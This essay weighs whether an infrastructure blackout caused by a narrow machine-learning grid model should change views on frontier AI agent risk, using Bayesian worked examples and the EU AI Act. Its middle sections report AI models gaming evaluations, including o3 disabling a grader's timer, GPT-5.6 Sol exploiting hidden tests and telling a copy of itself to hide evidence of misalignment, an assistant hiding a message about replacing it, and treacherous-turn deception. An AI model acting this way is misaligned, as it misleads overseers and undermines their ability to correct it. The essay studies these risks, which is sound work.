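# Whether infrastructure failures caused by narrow machine-learning systems would change views on the risk from frontier AI agents

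## The question, the systems and the people whose views might change

Operators of power grids, water works and railways have used machine learning for years, mostly in models that each do one task, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand or flagging a pump that is likely to fail. A narrow system is a model built and trained for one such task. AI companies now also offer frontier agents, which are general-purpose models at the leading edge of capability that use software tools to pursue tasks over many steps. Much of the current worry about AI concerns these agents, particularly frontier agent risk, the probability that they cause severe harm by acting against the intentions of their developers or users. A regional blackout caused by a narrow system would raise the questions of whether the event has any bearing on frontier agent risk and whether people would treat it as if it did.

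In a February press release, the business and technology consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a power grid's predictive model mistakes ordinary demand for a sign of instability and triggers load shedding (the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the rest of a grid running) across a region or even a country. The example involves no attacker, and Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst behind the prediction, suggests the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal".

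Gartner's prediction deserves little weight as a forecast. Gartner published no method or probability with it, and the trade publication CybersecAsia pointed out that it came in a press release, not in a study with a disclosed methodology. It is still a useful scenario, because the model in it does only one thing and no person or machine is trying to cause the outage.

### What the models do in a grid

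Grid operators need to forecast demand because supply must match it from moment to moment and large power stations can take hours to start. A forecasting model uses the weather, the time of day and past consumption to predict demand in megawatts for each coming interval. Zheng's *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, a presentation from the New England grid operator, calls this the most successful application of AI and machine learning in grid operations. Six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States met in September 2024, and most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasting and for deciding how much spare generation to hold in reserve, according to *AI in Power Systems*, a brief on the meeting by the Australian operator, AEMO.

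A control model outputs an action, such as changing a generator's setting or a switch's position. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards and penalties. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, describes reinforcement learning as a possible way to balance supply and demand. The two machine-learning tools that ERCOT lists as its own current ones are more modest. One forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads, and the other flags anomalies in market prices.

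*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, is the fullest official account of where these models are used. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies sort industrial networks into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5. Level 1 is the most relevant to Gartner's scenario because some modern controllers there already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

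It is unclear how many do so. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) found that use of traditional machine learning in operational technology was still fairly limited, partly because operators feared causing errors, and they found no explicit examples of generative AI there. They also complained that government reports often failed to specify which type of AI a utility was using. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) still lists demand forecasting and maintenance planning as the applications, and says uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back broader use.

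### How a wrong output becomes an outage

Gartner does not say what turns a demand forecast, which is only a number, into an instruction. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a region draws 40,000 megawatts on an ordinary winter evening, but a misplaced decimal in the temperature correction makes the model forecast 34,000. A second program compares the forecast with metered demand, classifies the 6,000-megawatt gap as a disturbance and issues an instruction to shed 6,000 megawatts of load, even though the generators are meeting demand without difficulty.

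If the software only advises, its recommendation appears on a screen and an operator decides. The operator also has other evidence, above all the frequency of the grid, which falls when supply runs short and would look normal in this case. According to kilovar1959 in *The October Tell*, a pseudonymous newsletter on the power industry, North American operators declare emergencies at three levels. At the first, all available generation is in use; at the second, measures to manage load are in effect; only at the third is the disconnection of ordinary customers imminent or under way. When PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., declared an emergency in October 2026, it never went past the first level. For a false alarm to cut off ordinary customers, it would have to take the control room to the third level, past several points at which somebody could notice the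 spare generation.

If the software acts directly, those pauses may disappear. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want a human in the loop, along with failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual control. But they also warn that false alarms distract operators and that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running the equipment without it.

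Protective relays also sit between an instruction and the equipment. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point on the network and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a fixed limit. It doesn't use a forecast, so a bad forecast cannot disable it. But relays are designed to protect equipment, and disconnecting a suburb does not damage transformers, so an ordinary relay would not block the false instruction. Relays could even widen the outage. If 6,000 megawatts of demand suddenly disappeared, generation would exceed consumption and frequency would rise. Relays at some power stations might then disconnect the generators to protect them from damage. If enough generators were disconnected, there would be a real shortage of power.

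In the more familiar kind of failure, the shortage is real from the start because demand exceeds the forecast and too little generation is ready to meet it. Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 had elements of this. According to MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas* (2023), a summary from a regional reliability body, unplanned generator outages and higher-than-expected demand led operators to shed load by hand in parts of the eastern United States. PJM's models under-forecast the peak by about 10%, Utility Dive reported, but PJM had scheduled what it believed was surplus generation and needed no rolling outages. Elliott is evidence about forecast errors of any origin, though it is not a known failure of machine learning. It is still a useful check on the Gartner scenario because the grid withstood a large error in a model's output where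 margins were wide. A regional blackout requires a thin margin or a missing check as well as a wrong output, so any honest investigation will find more than one cause.

### How a frontier agent differs

The most obvious difference between narrow systems and frontier agents is the range of tasks they can do. An excellent load forecaster can't do any other job, and sometimes it can't do its own under slightly different conditions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a drone controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions easily outflew it. A frontier agent also has weaknesses, but it can write code, summarise a maintenance log and query a database without being retrained between tasks.

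The systems also differ in how they plan. A forecaster maps inputs to an output and does nothing more until the next interval. A reinforcement-learning controller plans to a limited extent, because it weighs immediate reward against later rewards, but it can choose only among the actions its designers gave it. A frontier agent can break an open-ended goal into steps, detect that a step has failed and try another approach, including one that nobody listed in advance.

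How far either kind of system can reach depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A narrow system's output goes where engineers have connected it. In one example from CISA and its partners, a maintenance model has read-only access to plant data and only produces recommendations. A frontier agent with a command line and a set of credentials can run programs, move files and contact other systems. Darren Guccione, a security executive quoted by CybersecAsia, warns that when companies govern automated accounts poorly, a single misconfiguration can spread across the whole environment.

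The risk from frontier agents depends most on whether a system can model the people overseeing it. A demand forecaster has no representation of its operator, and its error is the same size whether or not anyone is checking. A frontier agent has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can predict what a supervisor will inspect and what would make them intervene. It can therefore behave differently when it is observed, though this ability does not by itself give it a tendency to do so. This makes deception possible, meaning conduct by an AI system that produces false beliefs in people and serves the system's objective. How often deception happens is an empirical question, and the agent incidents of 2026 are part of the evidence.

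The boundary between narrow systems and agents is somewhat blurry. CISA and its partners define an AI agent as software that can process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions using AI and machine-learning models, including systems that combine several machine-learning techniques. A forecasting model connected to a load-shedding switch might qualify, but it would still be narrow in the respects that matter for frontier agent risk, even if a statute or an incident database called it an agent.

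### Two questions and three audiences

Whether the blackout should change views on frontier agent risk depends on how much more probable such a blackout would be if frontier agents were dangerous than if they were not, regardless of how people react to it. Whether it would change views is a separate question, which researchers can study through surveys, experiments and the record of past accidents. People can easily confuse the two, for instance by arguing that a blackout must be a warning about agents because it would frighten everyone, or that it would frighten no one because it would prove nothing.

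"Everyone" is also too broad a category. The public would hear of the blackout through news and social media, probably before any engineer had found the cause. Something similar happened during PJM's emergency of October 2026. Posts spread the claim that the grid might have only about 900 megawatts of cushion left, and some people wondered whether Russian bots had written them. kilovar1959 explains that the 900 megawatts was a forecast of PJM's margin above its required reserve, so the real cushion was larger.

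Officials have to decide which systems a new rule should cover, and they can act on a grid failure without forming any opinion about frontier agents. Some are already examining narrow systems in their own right. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Many forecasters and AI researchers give explicit probabilities, so they can record an update (a change in the probability someone gives to a claim after learning something new). But they may not update much, because a forecaster who already expects narrow systems to fail occasionally will learn little from one more failure, however large the blackout.

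All three audiences may have to react before anyone knows how a failure happened, and perhaps no one will ever know. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

If a narrow machine-learning system caused a blackout, some people would probably dismiss it as a fault in grid software, not "real AI", with no bearing on frontier agents. Others would probably generalise, reasoning that AI blacked out a region, so AI is dangerous and more capable AI must be more so. Versions of both reactions have already appeared in response to Gartner's prediction, without any blackout. CybersecAsia reasonably attributes most of the danger to poor monitoring and over-privileged accounts, but an argument about service accounts in ports and power grids cannot support its closing suggestion that policymakers treat AI as a powerful tool and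 not as an existential threat. Voster generalises too far, from one badly configured predictive model to "modern AI models" as a class, which he compares to black boxes that even their developers cannot always predict. That is a fair description of a large neural network but a poor one of linear regression, which ERCOT lists among the methods for forecasting demand.

Whether a failure in a narrow system is evidence about frontier agents depends on whether they share its cause. A misplaced decimal is evidence of how a utility tests its updates, but it doesn't make any agent more likely to act against its users. The drone on the altered track suffered from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data it was trained on, which can affect learned systems of every size. Weak supervision is also relevant to agents, because the organisations that run narrow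 systems will run agents as well. A single blackout can have both kinds of cause. Suppose the investigators of the invented 6,000-megawatt case find the decimal, and also find that the operators saw a normal frequency on their screens but let the shedding continue for twenty minutes because the software had always been right before. The decimal has no bearing on frontier agents, but the operators' habit of trusting the software may, since the same habit would weaken the supervision of an agent.

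## What the failure of a narrow system is evidence for

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a blackout should change an estimate of frontier agent risk, once somebody supplies the numbers. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

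H is the claim that the feared harm from frontier agents will happen, so P(H) is frontier agent risk. E is the incident. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the incident if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If the ratio is 1, the incident should not change P(H), however many people lose power. The size of the blackout matters only if a large one is more probable when H is true than when H is false.

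### Three worked cases

The numbers in these cases are illustrative, not measured. Each case begins with a forecaster who puts the risk from frontier agents at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

The forecaster gives a blackout like the one in Gartner's scenario a probability of 0.30 over the next few years if H is true and 0.28 if H is false. The two differ slightly because a world that is careless with agents is probably a little more careless with grid software too. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.28, or about 1.07, which raises the odds of H from 0.111 to 0.119 and its probability from 10% to about 10.6%.

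Raising the estimate further after a blackout would require lowering it further if no blackout happened, because the two resulting estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average 10%. With the numbers above, a few years without a blackout would lower the estimate to 9.7%. Someone who gives the blackout a 28% chance and would jump to 30% if it happened must drop to about 2% if it doesn't. If they think a few years without a blackout wouldn't justify that drop, they can't consistently make the jump to 30%.

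A blackout can also be evidence about organisations. Suppose the forecaster is evenly split on whether operators deploy poorly tested AI, and puts frontier agent risk at 14% if they do and 6% if they don't. The average is still 10%. An investigation of the blackout then raises the belief in poor testing from 50% to 75%. If the blackout bears on frontier agent risk only through this belief, the new estimate is

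$$0.75 \times 14\% + 0.25 \times 6\% = 12\%$$

The evidence about testing is fairly strong, since moving from even odds to 3 to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 3. For frontier agent risk the ratio is only about 1.23, because poor testing is one of several influences on whether agents cause harm. Even certainty that operators test badly would raise the estimate to 14% at most. A forecaster with these beliefs should have set the likelihoods for the Gartner scenario further apart from the start, at about 0.30 and 0.24. The gap between 10.6% and 12% comes from a disagreement about how much the organisations that run grid software have in common with those that build and run agents.

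Now suppose investigators find that a load-shedding controller had kept its score high by falsifying the readings on the operators' screens. The forecaster had given such an incident a probability of 0.10 if H is true and 0.01 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 10/9 and the estimate to about 53%. The incident is far stronger evidence than an ordinary blackout, even though it was less probable under both hypotheses, because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio. The result is very sensitive to the 0.01, which is also the hardest number to justify. If the forecaster had given the incident a probability of 0.03 when frontier agents are harmless, the estimate would rise to only 27%.

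### Which features tell explanations apart

An investigator who suspects deception, or something similar, has to rule out more ordinary explanations first. Behaviour is goal-directed, rather than a single wrong output, if the system keeps working towards an outcome and changes its means when blocked. The model in Gartner's example would keep producing the same bad number whatever the operators did. If operators blocked a controller at one substation and it then shed the same load through another, that would be evidence of goal-directed behaviour, provided no engineer had programmed the second route as a backup.

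A system that causes a failure while pursuing a goal may still have a harmless objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a widely cited survey of accident risks, describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power. Such an agent could be pursuing exactly what its designers wanted, and better data would prevent the overload. Goal-directed behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether the objective or a false belief was at fault.

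Evidence of deception helps distinguish error from concealment, but less cleanly than the jump to 53% suggests. Suppose a utility trains an alarm filter on ratings from its operators, who give low ratings to alarms that disturb them at night. The filter learns to suppress alarms at night, and the operators come to believe that the grid is calm. This counts as deception because it produces false beliefs and serves the filter's objective, but the filter has no representation of what anyone believes. Its behavior is evidence of a badly chosen training signal. A likelihood ratio near 10 would require stronger evidence, such as a filter that sounded alarms during inspections and suppressed them afterwards, which would be hard to explain unless the system could in some way represent its own supervision.

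When a system doesn't respond to operators' attempts to correct it, the most likely explanations are mechanical, such as a jammed valve or a dropped connection. Ordinary controllers also undo people's changes by design, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. A clumsy safety measure could have the same effect. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state will resist changes that others make.

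Resistance to correction is therefore most informative when a system interferes with the means of correcting it, for example by cancelling the operators' passwords, and does so only when a correction would stop it from completing its task. This pattern helps distinguish a system with an objective that people can no longer revise from faulty equipment. It is also more directly relevant to severe harm than the other features are, because people can usually limit the damage from an error they can correct.

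Generality means that the same behavior appears across unrelated tasks, which distinguishes a tendency produced by a training method from a flaw in one product. A single narrow system can't show generality because it has only one task, but similar failures in a power grid, a waterworks and a railway that used models from different developers would come close to showing it.

The test is easier to run with frontier models. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a model short of its sales quota could log an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing it. Every frontier model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often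 and two Claude models least often. A bug in a single test could not explain gaming across so many settings and models.

The remaining feature is whether the conduct comes from training or from a configuration error, such as a misplaced decimal. After a grid failure, investigators can restore the correct settings and replay the day's data. If the false instruction disappears, the configuration was at fault. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in this kind of training. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the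 harder tasks to cheat.

The effects of training and configuration are not clearly separable, however. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that a model's own tendencies affect how often it cheats, and that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can too. A learned tendency may appear only under particular configurations.

The features also depend on each other. A vendor could write software that falsifies readings to hide the vendor's own mistakes, but that deception would not be evidence about what training produces. Nor does the severity of a failure make up for a missing feature. In 2018 an autonomous Uber SUV killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the National Academies, its vision system had kept switching between classifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.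 The error served no objective, and the system concealed nothing.

### Whether a shared fault means a shared danger

A narrow failure without deception might still be evidence about frontier agents if the same process causes failures in small and large systems. The main candidates are distribution shift and specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes both in quite small systems. In one example, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. The paper's examples of distribution shift include speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and did very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

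Amodei and colleagues thought it more fruitful to look for general causes of these cases than to treat each as one designer's mistake. One cause is that designers can often measure only part of what they want. Another is that a measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises hard for the measure. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour the bleach down the drain. These causes do not disappear as systems grow, and Amodei and colleagues expected gaming to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex.

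Distribution shift remains common in deployed narrow models. Medical-imaging models lose accuracy on scanners that didn't supply their training data, according to the National Academies, and models that diagnose pneumonia do poorly at hospitals not represented in their training data. The 2020 lockdowns caused a similar problem for electricity forecasts.

Specification gaming has since appeared in frontier models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mainly examines o3, an OpenAI model. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, the model wrote code that found the correct answer the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism that would have measured the code's real running time. METR detected gaming in only 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model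 could see the whole scoring function.

A year later, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In some runs, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post on the evaluation, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

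So narrow systems and frontier agents share at least one fault, but this doesn't mean they pose the same danger. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes misalignment in both to reward hacking and distribution shift, but describes the likely results as inaccurate or unexpected outputs in narrow systems and possibly devastating consequences in much more advanced ones. If the same fault can have such different consequences, most of the danger must come from something else. Amodei and colleagues thought that more autonomy, more complex environments and wider use of reinforcement learning would increase the danger.

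METR contrasts o3 with an older program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The older program had no representation of how people intended the game to work, so its gaming of the score reflected a limit of ability. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-processor task adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. Engineers can usually repair a narrow controller by correcting its objective, but clearer instructions will not help much if an agent can already describe accurately what people want and cheats anyway.

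Even so, METR in 2025 called the cheating it had observed "relatively benign", because the models cheated in obvious ways and described their methods openly. The more immediate harm was that cheating made the models' abilities harder to measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. If evaluators can't tell what an agent can do, they will also struggle to judge how dangerous it is.

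If a pump controller in a waterworks gamed its objective and flooded a treatment plant, the incident would confirm that trained systems can game their objectives, which the earlier examples had already established. It would add very little evidence about whether agents do so, because METR has tested agents directly and agents have caused incidents of their own, including the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face. It would add almost no evidence about whether gaming by agents leads to severe harm, which is much harder to establish.

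The flood's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for a reader of METR's work. It could be higher for someone who had assumed that trained systems do what their designers specify. That person might reasonably set the likelihoods at 0.30 and 0.20 and raise their estimate from 10% to 14%, though they would learn more from reading the evaluations.

The argument from shared institutions is less vulnerable to this problem, because tests of a model cannot show how carefully a utility will install it. Technical accounts of AI accidents can also miss careless installation and similar causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 categories with real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks do not address. The 2016 scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so a rushed installation or an ignored warning has no obvious place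 in it.

But only some of the same institutions are responsible for both kinds of system. A utility or its contractor misconfigures the load forecaster, while an AI company trains the agent. METR credits OpenAI with monitoring its internal deployments extensively and with not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. A blackout would be evidence about the customers who will run agents and the regulators who will inspect them, but not about either of these practices. Its weight therefore depends on how much of the risk arises after an agent leaves its developer. Utilities might also test more carefully after a blackout, which would reduce the actual danger even as people raised their estimate of how careless utilities had been.

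### Accidents that make smarter systems look safer

A failure caused by incompetence could even lead people to worry less about capable systems. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*), the philosopher imagines a period in which AI systems drive cars and trains and control military drones. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's errors of judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for better systems with more common sense. As the systems improve, accidents become rarer, and people conclude from real data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

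In Bostrom's scenario, researchers test a much more general AI in a closed environment and release it because it behaves well there. He argues that greater intelligence makes a system safer only up to a point, beyond which it makes the system more dangerous. In what he calls a treacherous turn, a system whose aims conflict with people's cooperates while it is weak, because it can't succeed otherwise, and stops cooperating when it is strong enough to prevail.

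Accidents among weak systems would become rarer as the systems got smarter, whether smarter systems are safer at every level of ability or only until they can defeat their overseers. It is therefore a mistake to treat a falling accident rate among weak systems as evidence for the first hypothesis over the second. Applied to the grid, the argument implies that a utility would respond to a blackout caused by a crude forecaster by buying a better one. If blackouts then became less frequent, people might feel more comfortable about advanced AI in general. However, Bostrom's passage is a story, and he offers no evidence that people would reason this way.

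The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in 2016 that a system with limited resources could learn human values much more easily than it could fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". Others have developed this into a scenario called the sordid stumble, in which an AI with undesirable values reveals them before it can deceive well enough to hide them. *Treacherous Turn*, an online explainer, says that which of the two scenarios is more likely depends on questions such as how common deception is and how complex and fragile human values are. If Goertzel is right, people will get a warning from clumsy deception by fairly general systems, but not from a narrow system such as a load forecaster.

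Stuart Armstrong and a co-author answered that a system can manipulate people from the beginning, without first going through a stage of clumsy lying in which it could be caught. They imagine a company that trains a newsfeed to show people only unbiased stories, using readers' own labels to measure bias. The newsfeed learns to choose stories that readers call unbiased, whether or not they are. At first it finds stories that please a few predictable readers. It then finds that certain stories change what readers will accept, and eventually it develops a general strategy for pushing each kind of reader towards beliefs that lead them to give it better labels.

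The newsfeed is a narrow system, so this example is relevant to infrastructure. It shows how a simple training signal could produce deception in the broad sense, which is another reason to doubt that every deceptive incident deserves a ratio of 10. A commenter on the post replied that developers could put the system in a simulated world and see whether it manipulated the simulated people there. That would work on a simple newsfeed, which should behave the same way in a test, but a more capable system might recognise the test and behave differently.

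If a system can pass a test by recognising it, it is unclear how much good behaviour in tests shows about safety. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher compares Bostrom's position to sceptical theism, which holds that people can't infer that suffering is pointless because it appears so, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly holds that people can't infer that an AI is safe from its good behaviour in tests. He even allows that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate place too much trust in their next design. Danaher argues that such reasoning may either show that Bostrom's position is absurd or give people a further reason to share Bostrom's worry. He wants the debate to settle what standards apply to claims about what a superintelligence could do.

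Under Bayes' rule, good behaviour in a test should lower the estimate of a system's risk to the extent that a dangerous system would have been less likely than a safe one to behave that way. A dangerous system that can't recognise a test will probably fail it, so a pass is informative, but one that can recognise it may pass as easily as a safe system. A load forecaster can't recognise a test, so engineers can treat its record as a representative sample of its performance under the conditions they tried. They can't treat an agent's record the same way, because the agent might have recognised the test.

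In Bostrom's story, conduct improves steadily with ability, but METR's recent results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a highly capable model that cheats more often than its predecessors did on the same software. Anyone who follows such evaluations has little reason to conclude that smarter systems are safer, though people who hear only about blackouts and the improved forecasters that replace the failed ones might still conclude it.

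### If the evidence comes too late

The argument so far might suggest counting only infrastructure incidents that involve deception, but the most dangerous agents would be the least likely to be caught deceiving anyone. The 0.10 in the worked case is the probability that a deceptive incident happens and is discovered. If frontier agents are dangerous partly because they conceal things well, that probability might be only 0.02. The probability of a discovered case if they are harmless would stay at 0.01, because clumsy deception by harmless systems would still be discovered. The ratio would then fall from 10 to 2, and a discovered case would raise the estimate from 10% to only 18%. The absence of a discovered case would offer almost no reassurance, since it would lower the estimate only to 9.9%.

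METR treats GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour in its tests as somewhat reassuring, because methods that caught it would probably also catch worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Incidents reported by OpenAI support this concern, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned in 2025 that developers who penalise every cheat their monitors catch may teach models to cheat in ways the monitors miss.

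Danaher's complaint applies here too, because if people worry more when models misbehave and also when they stop, the worry is impossible to test. METR avoids this by asking why the misbehaviour stopped, which it says outsiders can't establish without deep access to a developer's internal systems. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested a more direct check, in which developers plant vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and watch for an agent that exploits them. They added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it, so the check is most useful early, while agents still make mistakes when they try to hide something. A failed attempt to hide something in a test harms nobody, but it can be better evidence about frontier agents than a regional blackout, and it may come years before a successful deception that somebody happens to discover.

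## Whether the failure would be classed as AI

Few people would connect a blackout with frontier agents unless somebody had first called it an AI failure. Journalists, regulators and the editors of incident databases use different criteria to decide what counts as one. Some criteria exclude forecasting models trained on data, and others include software that uses no machine learning.

### The AI effect

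People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine, which is known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that other fields absorb the techniques that work, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. Douglas Hofstadter recorded a shorter version as Tesler's theorem: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In a question-and-answer article from Oxford University Press (2014), Bostrom mentions that AI researchers complain about this. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, for example, critics objected that it relied on brute force and understood nothing.

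Demand forecasting is an obvious candidate for losing the "AI" label, since it is old and unglamorous. But these remarks are informal and mostly about techniques that succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what people would call a technique that had just caused a regional blackout. Marketing also makes the label more likely to be used. Researchers sometimes avoided the term "AI" when the field had a poor reputation, whereas companies now use it freely. A vendor that had sold a utility an "AI-powered" forecaster would find it hard to drop the label after a failure, though it might still blame a bad setting or the operators. Experiments that compare reactions to "AI" and "algorithm" can test how much the label matters.

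Dropping the label "AI" is sometimes reasonable. A straight line fitted to ten years of temperatures and loads has almost nothing in common with a frontier agent, and people who hear it called AI may imagine a much more capable system.

### Whether a demand forecaster is an AI system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines AI systems in enough detail that the definition can be applied to a grid model. An AI system must be machine-based, have some autonomy, and infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It does not have to keep learning after deployment, so a forecasting model whose parameters never change can still qualify.

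Inference is the hardest part of the definition to apply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025, revised July 2025) treat it as the indispensable feature, the one that separates AI from software that only executes rules written by people. A model trained on labelled examples normally meets this requirement. Most models that forecast electricity demand are trained this way, with past weather as the input and the load that followed as the label.

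The Commission then excludes several kinds of system, including some that learn from data. It excludes basic data processing, such as sorting a database or calculating an average from a survey, and classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches moves with a hand-written scoring formula. It also excludes simple prediction systems, whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Its examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and forecasting how many items a shop will sell each day.

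The remaining exclusion covers systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and the Commission lists linear and logistic regression among these methods. The Commission suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into official guidance, because it treats a technique's age as a reason to stop calling it AI.

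Whether a demand forecaster counts as AI depends on how it was built. One that repeats last week's average falls outside the definition, but one that finds complex correlations between smart-meter data, weather forecasts and consumers' habits meets it, because the Commission gives almost exactly this system as an example of AI. Linear regression, which ERCOT lists among the methods for forecasting demand, is harder to classify. The guidelines mention it under the exclusion for optimisation methods, and a utility could argue either that this exclusion covers its forecaster or that the forecaster is supervised learning like any other.

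In another example, the Commission excludes a satellite operator's system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, partly because it performs about as well as established methods. This makes the boundary even less certain, because a utility could use the same reasoning to claim that a neural network isn't an AI system if it forecasts no better than the regression it replaced.

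The day after the guidelines first appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines had not settled what the definition of an AI system means. The complaint seems fair for grid forecasters. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

### Whether anyone would have to report the blackout

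To be reportable, a failure must involve an AI system and must also be a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. European Commission (2025) draft guidance on reporting lists these as death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

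A blackout disrupts critical infrastructure, but operators usually reverse it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), "serious" and "irreversible" are two tiers in the draft, and the test of seriousness is an imminent threat. In the invented 6,000-megawatt case, the operators let the shedding run for twenty minutes. If they then restored everyone's supply, the disruption would be hard to call irreversible. The blackout could still qualify through another outcome, such as the death of a patient whose home ventilator lost power. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's vague terms.

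The reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act also applies only to high-risk systems, as Freshfields notes in its summary of the draft. For infrastructure, a high-risk system is one intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law-firm briefing on the Commission's separate draft guidelines for high-risk systems, adds that the operator must be officially designated a "critical entity". The same model at a smaller utility without that status would not be high-risk.

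The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission web page, gives examples of grid systems that are and are not high-risk. A system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. A system that forecasts grid imbalances every fifteen minutes is not high-risk either, even though the Commission accepts that its malfunction could affect stability and interrupt supply. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown is high-risk, but an anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks is not.

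The model in Gartner's scenario, which looks for signs of instability, resembles the high-risk anomaly detector more than the forecaster. In the invented 6,000-megawatt case, the learned model only forecasts, and a second program orders the shedding. If the second program only applies a threshold that an engineer chose, it isn't an AI system. Neither program, considered separately, would then trigger a report under the Act, because the forecaster isn't high-risk and the second program, though dangerous, isn't AI.

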